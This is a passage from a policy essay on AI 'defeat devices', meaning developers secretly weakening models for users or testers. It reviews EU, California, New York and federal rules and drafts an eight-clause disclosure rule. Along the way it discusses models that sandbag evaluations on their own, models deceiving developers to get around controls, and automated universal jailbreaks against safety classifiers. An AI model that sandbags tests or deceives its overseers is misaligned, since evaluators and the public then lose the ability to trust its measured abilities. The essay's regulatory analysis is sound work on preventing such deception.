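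The ban's scope depends on the phrase "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Meta's claim about Llama 4's rank on LMArena and Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 when no fallback occurred would both fall outside the ban, because they were about the models' quality and not about a risk of this kind.

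The law's incident-reporting requirement has a similar limit. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a developer must notify the state if its model deceives *the developer* to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. If Claude did remove a rule from a dating app without telling its customer, Anthropic would not have to report it under this provision.

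One commenter on *What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does* worried that companies would avoid the ban by talking less about catastrophic risk. That could happen in interviews and blog posts, but the required reports limit how much a developer can leave unsaid.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The amendment brought it closer to California's law, partly by using revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

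The ban on false statements again concerns catastrophic risk, so a developer that fooled its testers and published the results would be in much the same legal position in both states. According to the National Law Review, an earlier version of the law also covered knowing "omissions" in the documents that developers had to produce. That wording would have suited hidden degradation better, because a developer that conceals a restriction often makes no false statement, though its report can still mislead by leaving the restriction out.

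The transparency report might also require developers to disclose hidden degradation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists a model's intended uses and "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on use" among the report's required contents. California requires the same item. Fable 5's classifier checked every customer's requests, so the restriction arguably applied generally. But Anthropic let the affected users ask their questions and gave them worse answers, and a court could decide that this restricted the model's performance, not its use.

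Even on the broad reading, Anthropic probably complied, since it described the restriction in its system card. A developer that put nothing in writing would be more likely to have broken the law. New York's law lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules, so that office might be able to clarify the point without new legislation.

The December 2025 order behind the FTC's proposal also puts pressure on both states. It directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

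### The federal government's voluntary measures

On June 2, 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5, Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Under the framework, the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Companies may therefore feel pressure to take part in the reviews even though they are voluntary.

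The framework is not public. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to release it (ARI, 2026), but as of early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer must submit the same version it will sell, or whether it must report a restriction it adds in the last week before launch.

A developer would still take a serious risk by submitting a disguised model. Lying to the government about a material fact is a federal crime, even if the company volunteered the information. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew its statement was false.

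On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work.

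The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

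An auditor with good access could catch a developer that tests one model and sells another, since the controls are supposed to cover both training and deployment. But the audit might miss secret degradation. The accord, as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), has auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. An auditor could have examined Fable 5's hidden classifier and found that it was working as intended.

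The companies' promises may still have some legal force, because a company that advertises an independent audit and then deceives the auditor may also be deceiving its customers under consumer law.

### Users who get less than the model can give

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Testers see a weakened model | Users secretly get worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026; the Code is voluntary | Probably a breach | Probably allowed as a safety measure, if the AI Office knows |
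| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | A breach if it makes a statement about catastrophic risk misleading | Mostly not covered; the developer may have to list it as a restriction on use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
| June executive order | Voluntary; the framework is unpublished | Unknown, but lying to officials can be a crime | Unknown |
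| White House accord | Voluntary; first deadlines on December 31, 2026 | Contrary to the commitment, with no set penalty | Not covered |

The last column is mostly empty because lawmakers wrote these rules to prevent disasters. A safety law can reasonably not cover a disappointing answer about web design. A law that required every model to do its best on every request would also prohibit many useful safeguards.

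But a hidden restriction can itself make AI less safe if it misleads safety researchers or independent testers, and none of these regimes clearly requires a developer to warn them when it happens.

The Code of Practice even gives AI companies a slight incentive to hide restrictions, because a hidden restriction and a visible fallback both count as safety measures and the hidden one brings fewer complaints. The AI Office would learn of the hidden restriction from the Model Report, but an engineer whose training run is failing has no right to read that report.

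## What would a defeat-device rule for AI say?

A defeat-device rule for AI would ban developers from secretly giving users or testers a worse system than they expect, and would require them to report every restriction that could have this effect. No legislature or regulator has adopted such a rule. Most of its clauses could be based on precedents from cars and consumer products, but it would also need to require notice to the user, which the car rules do not.

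### What others have proposed

The published proposal closest to a ban is *Notes on Inference Integrity*, which the research organisation Forethought wrote after the Fable 5 episode. It suggests that AI companies pledge not to use undisclosed changes that apply only to some requests. Companies would prominently announce any conditional changes they did make, and employees could reasonably blow the whistle if their company broke the pledge.

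Many developers publish a "model spec", which sets out how a model should behave. Forethought would extend the spec to cover the whole system, including the classifiers and other software around the model. Under Anthropic's spec, called Claude's constitution, Claude should either help as well as it can or be open about where it is holding back. Anthropic trained the model towards that standard, then added software to Fable 5 that had the opposite effect.

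GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers regularly report how well their models follow their specs and document significant violations. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* argues for publishing system prompts. xAI published its system prompts after its chatbot Grok inserted rants about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers. The company blamed the incident on a rogue employee.

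Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored nine AI developers on what outsiders can learn about changes to their models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model now answering customers was the one in those results. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for new duties:

- A large change in a model's abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation.
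- A smaller but measurable drift in its behaviour would require updated documentation.
- A change to the system prompt, a classifier, the routing between models or the computation allowed per answer would require a log entry within a fixed time.

These triggers would catch many silent changes after release, but probably not Fable 5's original restriction, which was already there on launch day.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists information about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance that developers could publish or give to an authority in confidential periodic reports. It covers models that developers use inside their own companies, but a report on hidden restrictions could work in much the same way.

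Ferrara does not draft a rule, but he recommends borrowing four things from emissions enforcement: comparisons between test and ordinary behaviour, checks during real use, strict liability for devices that a developer builds, and a right for third parties to take action.

### A draft rule

The following draft combines these proposals with the precedents. It is inferred from them and does not state existing law, and the numbers are only examples.

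1. A developer may not make an AI system behave materially differently in an evaluation than in ordinary use unless it tells the evaluator. Nor may it use a hidden restriction to give users materially worse answers than it has led them to expect.
2. A restriction is any part of the system, such as a classifier, prompt, routing rule or add-on to the model, that treats some requests differently from others and makes the answers worse, whatever its purpose. It is hidden if the affected user gets no notice with the answer. A difference is material if the success rate on the affected tasks changes by at least five percentage points.
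3. The authority may permit a hidden restriction for up to 90 days at a time if the developer shows that it prevents a specific and serious harm and that no visible restriction would do so. Cost and launch dates are not valid reasons. The authority may not permit a developer to mislead an official evaluation.
4. Before switching on any restriction, the developer must enter it in a confidential register, with its trigger, method, measured effect, expected share of traffic, error rate and justification.
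5. When a material restriction affects an answer, the developer must tell the user so and name the model that answered. A company that builds on the developer's model must pass the notice on.
6. If the authority questions a restriction, the developer must show that it complies, and must supply the request logs, the software and an unrestricted version for comparison.
7. The authority and independent researchers may test the system through ordinary customer accounts. A developer may not forbid this in its terms of service.
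8. A developer that leaves a restriction out of the register must pay a daily penalty, even if the restriction did no harm.

The flat ban, the burden of proof and the power to test in normal use come from the American car rules, and the necessity test comes from the European ones. The duty to report every restriction, and the penalty for not reporting even if there is no other violation, follow the Fiat Chrysler, Daimler and Cummins cases. The notice to users comes from consumer law.

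### How the clauses would work

The authority would have to prove that the design was deliberate, but not that the developer meant to deceive anyone or reduce quality. A developer that added a filter to make responses more polite, and accidentally made the coding advice worse, would have to answer for it, much as GM had to answer for a chip that it said prevented stalling. A server fault would not count, because nobody designed it to treat some requests differently.

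The exception is looser in one respect than the European one for engines, which the Court of Justice limits to immediate risks. A dangerous answer from an AI model usually does its harm months later, after somebody has acted on it, so a strict requirement of immediacy would rule out almost every safety reason a developer could give. The 90-day limit is meant to compensate for this looseness, since the developer would have to keep proving that a visible restriction would not work.

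The register covers harmless restrictions for the same reasons that car manufacturers must report every auxiliary emission control device (AECD). It leaves out changes that apply to everyone, such as the lower default effort in Claude Code. Abraham and Bucknall's triggers would suit those changes better.

Many contracts would have to change to allow testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers either prohibited benchmarking or banned competitive uses in terms broad enough to discourage it. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for disclosure, prohibited benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its ban on competing uses, and benchmarking was among the reasons, according to press reports. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing by auditors and academics, possibly on condition that they notify the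 developer within a set time. The notice would have to come after the test so that the developer couldn't prepare for the test.

Testers also need to know that the system has not changed since they examined it. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, already gives each version an identifier calculated from its contents, so any change produces a new identifier. For the draft rule, the identifier would have to cover the prompts and classifiers as well as the model.

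Whistleblowers could expose what testers miss. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), an analysis of approval rules for advanced AI, an employee revealed Volkswagen's use of a defeat device in August 2015, shortly before the company admitted it. The analysis adds that developers have new ways to defeat regulators because how AI models work is poorly understood.

The penalty should be charged by the day, a different unit from the one used for cars. A fine for each affected request would be lowest for rare restrictions, which are the hardest to find. At $10 a request, a restriction that affected 3,000 requests would cost the developer $30,000. At $100,000 a day, the penalty would be $200,000 for a restriction that lasted two days and $36.5 million for one that lasted a year. The developer would therefore have a good reason to report an omission early.

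### Does notice help attackers?

The most serious objection to the draft is that a notice helps automated attacks, which learn from each prompt that a safeguard catches. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* recounts that the UK AI Security Institute's automated method could find universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a safeguard on many different requests, against Anthropic's classifiers. The danger is therefore real, and it applies to visible safeguards already in use.

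One reply is to make the notice generic, so that the user learns that the answer was restricted but not why. An attacker would not learn the reason but could still tell whether a prompt had passed, which is all an automated attack needs. A developer could hide that too by attaching the same notice to every request about machine learning. But if those requests made up 3 percent of traffic and restricted ones made up 0.03 percent, only one notice in 100 would be genuine, and users would soon ignore them all.

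Telling users about restrictions 30 days later would do more to slow attackers. An attacker who needed the result of one attempt to write the next could make only about 12 attempts a year. The attacker could still send thousands of variations at once and wait for the results, so the delay wouldn't stop the search. The notice would also come too late for an engineer who had already put the weak code into a product, though she could go back and check it.

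The developer could also tell only the authority. Attackers would then learn nothing from the disclosure unless somebody stole the register, which would be a guide to every safeguard in the industry. The developer could reduce that risk by keeping the most sensitive details on its own premises for inspectors to read. But the user would be no better off than the first users of Fable 5.

Disclosure to the authority is an even weaker protection if the government wants the restriction. Forethought warns that governments could press AI companies to alter answers, as they have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain speech. It also warns that a company could aim a hidden change at a political party or a single person. An official who had asked for such a change would be unlikely to object to seeing it in the register. The authority should therefore publish the number of hidden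 restrictions it has permitted and the general areas they cover, even if it keeps the details secret.

Immediate notice seems the best default, even though a visible classifier may catch more harmless requests. Developers have other ways to stop an automated search, such as suspending an account that sets off the classifier hundreds of times. The draft allows secrecy where these measures fail, but requires the developer to prove that they do.

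### Is there anything to measure against?

AI has no published limit like the one for car exhaust. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the FTC's proposal because no neutral model exists to serve as a baseline. Critics could raise the same objection to the draft, but it is much weaker there because the draft compares the system with itself. If a classifier triggers a restriction, the developer can switch the restriction off and run the same tasks again.

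This reply does not work for limits that a developer builds in during training, such as those in Fable 5.2, because there may be no unrestricted copy of the model. The draft leaves such limits to consumer law, so a developer could avoid the register by making its model worse for everybody. Safety researchers and students would then lose the same ability as the competitors the developer was worried about. But the developer would also have a weaker product, and outside testers could measure the weakness.

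Frequent updates are a practical problem. DeepSeek kept one model name, "deepseek-chat", through ten documented releases in 19 months. Requiring official approval for each change would delay useful repairs, so the draft requires only a register entry, which a developer could largely automate. Abraham and Bucknall point out that aircraft, medicines and medical devices already have rules on reporting changes, though they do not claim that the risks are the same. They also expect some developers to tune their systems to the authority's questions. Changing the questions regularly and keeping some secret would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

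### Would the rule punish ordinary engineering?

Developers adjust their systems constantly, and most adjustments help some users more than others. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC's proposal misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means for those systems. A badly written defeat-device rule could reflect the same misunderstanding and treat every instruction about tone as a suspected cheat.

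The five-point threshold is meant to prevent this, and it also keeps enforcement affordable. Suppose an unrestricted system succeeds on 60 percent of tasks. A tester would need to run about 1,500 tasks on each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 55 percent, and about 38,000 to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 59 percent. Hardly anyone would pay to run that many, and few users would notice a one-point drop.

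The rule would let a company route easy questions to a cheaper model without notice, as long as the answers were nearly as good. Saving money would not excuse a material loss of quality that users don't know about. Open refusals would also be legal, because the user knows that the model has not helped. But a company would break the rule if its model claimed not to know something it could have explained, since the user would mistake a restriction for a lack of ability.

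### Would anyone read the notices?

People ignore notices they see too often. A permanent line at the bottom of the screen would probably not be clear enough to meet the FTC's proposed standard. A message that appears only with restricted answers has a better chance, particularly if it offers a way to report a mistake or try another model. But if the restrictions are broad, even these messages will become routine.

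The wording also affects how easily a developer could challenge the rule on free-speech grounds. The name of the model that answered is a plain fact, but a requirement to state publicly how much worse the answer was would be easier to challenge, because Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation consider today's benchmarks too flawed for mandatory disclosure. The draft therefore puts the size of the reduction in the confidential register, which would probably be easier to defend in court, though a developer might challenge that too.

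### Five situations

| Situation | Answer under the draft | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A visible fallback to a weaker model | Lawful if the developer registers it | How to make other companies pass the notice on |
| A silent limit on competitors' work | Unlawful | Very little |
| Reduced computation at peak hours | Lawful if the loss is small, otherwise the developer must give notice | Which tasks to measure |
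| A model weakened only for a government danger test | Unlawful, with no exception | What to do if the model underperforms by itself |
| A silent limit on weapons-related requests | Unlawful without permission | Whether the authority should give permission |

**A visible fallback.** Anthropic kept a visible fallback for Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, and the draft is meant to encourage this arrangement. As Interconnects noted at Fable 5's launch, the public may not get the benchmarked performance if safety filters send some questions to a weaker model. Even with a visible fallback, the draft would require the developer to publish results for the system as sold, or state clearly that it had tested something else.

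The rule would make no exception for a silent limit on competitors' work that protects a commercial lead. A developer might give a better reason, as Anthropic did in June, when a spokesperson told Fortune that the safeguards kept foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). That may justify a restriction, but Anthropic gave this reason while announcing that the restriction would become visible, so it hardly shows that secrecy was necessary.

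**Reduced computation at peak hours.** This restriction depends on how busy the service is, so it belongs in the register. Whether users must get a notice depends on which tasks are tested. For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of requests are easy and the system answers 95 percent of them well at any hour. On the hard 20 percent, its success rate falls from 60 to 45 percent when the service is busy. The overall average falls from 88 to 85 percent. That drop is below the threshold, but people with hard problems lose a quarter of their good answers.

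The authority could measure hard tasks separately, but it would then need a rule for what counts as hard, and developers would dispute that rule. A developer could avoid the problem by making people wait longer at busy times, which they would notice, or by letting them choose between a quick answer and a careful one.

The draft rule applies most clearly to a model weakened only for a government test of how dangerous it is. The rule applies even if the test is voluntary, because officials may rely on the result either way. Ordinary users get the full model and need no notice, but the developer must tell the evaluator that the tested model was weakened. A developer may submit a version with extra safeguards if it says so and also supplies the version without them.

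The answer is less clear if the model sandbags by itself. The draft does not hold a developer responsible for behaviour it neither designed nor knew about. But a developer that found the behaviour and submitted the results without a warning would be misleading the evaluator. Apollo Research recommends that American defence, intelligence and standards agencies test for sandbagging by checking whether models deliberately answer questions wrongly.

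Holding the developer responsible for more than this is difficult. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a contract clause, proposed by the American lawyers Irvin, Pryor, Chang and Wiley, in which a developer promises that it has done nothing to induce, enable or permit sandbagging, that it knows of no sandbagging by its model, and that it has reasonable safeguards against it. Gilbert + Tobin doubts that a developer could honestly promise all of this, because any sufficiently advanced model may be *capable* of sandbagging. The promises about knowledge and safeguards are more realistic, and a regulator could ask for them too.

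**A silent limit on weapons-related requests** is the hardest case. Someone who gets an open refusal can reword the question or try another model, while someone who gets a subtly useless answer may waste months on it. Many people would welcome that delay if the user were planning a poisoning. But a classifier can't reliably distinguish a poisoner from a hospital toxicologist, and a deliberately incomplete answer about a toxin could harm a patient.

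A visible fallback already withholds the stronger model's knowledge, so the developer would have to show what secrecy adds. It could cite the universal jailbreaks as evidence that attackers defeat visible classifiers. The authority could reply that the developer should improve the classifier or check users' identities before answering such questions. Reasonable officials could disagree about this, and they would have to decide in private, on evidence outsiders could not examine. If they permitted a silent limit, they should at least require it to leave out dangerous details and never supply false ones, because a doctor may notice a gap in an answer but is unlikely to notice a wrong dose.
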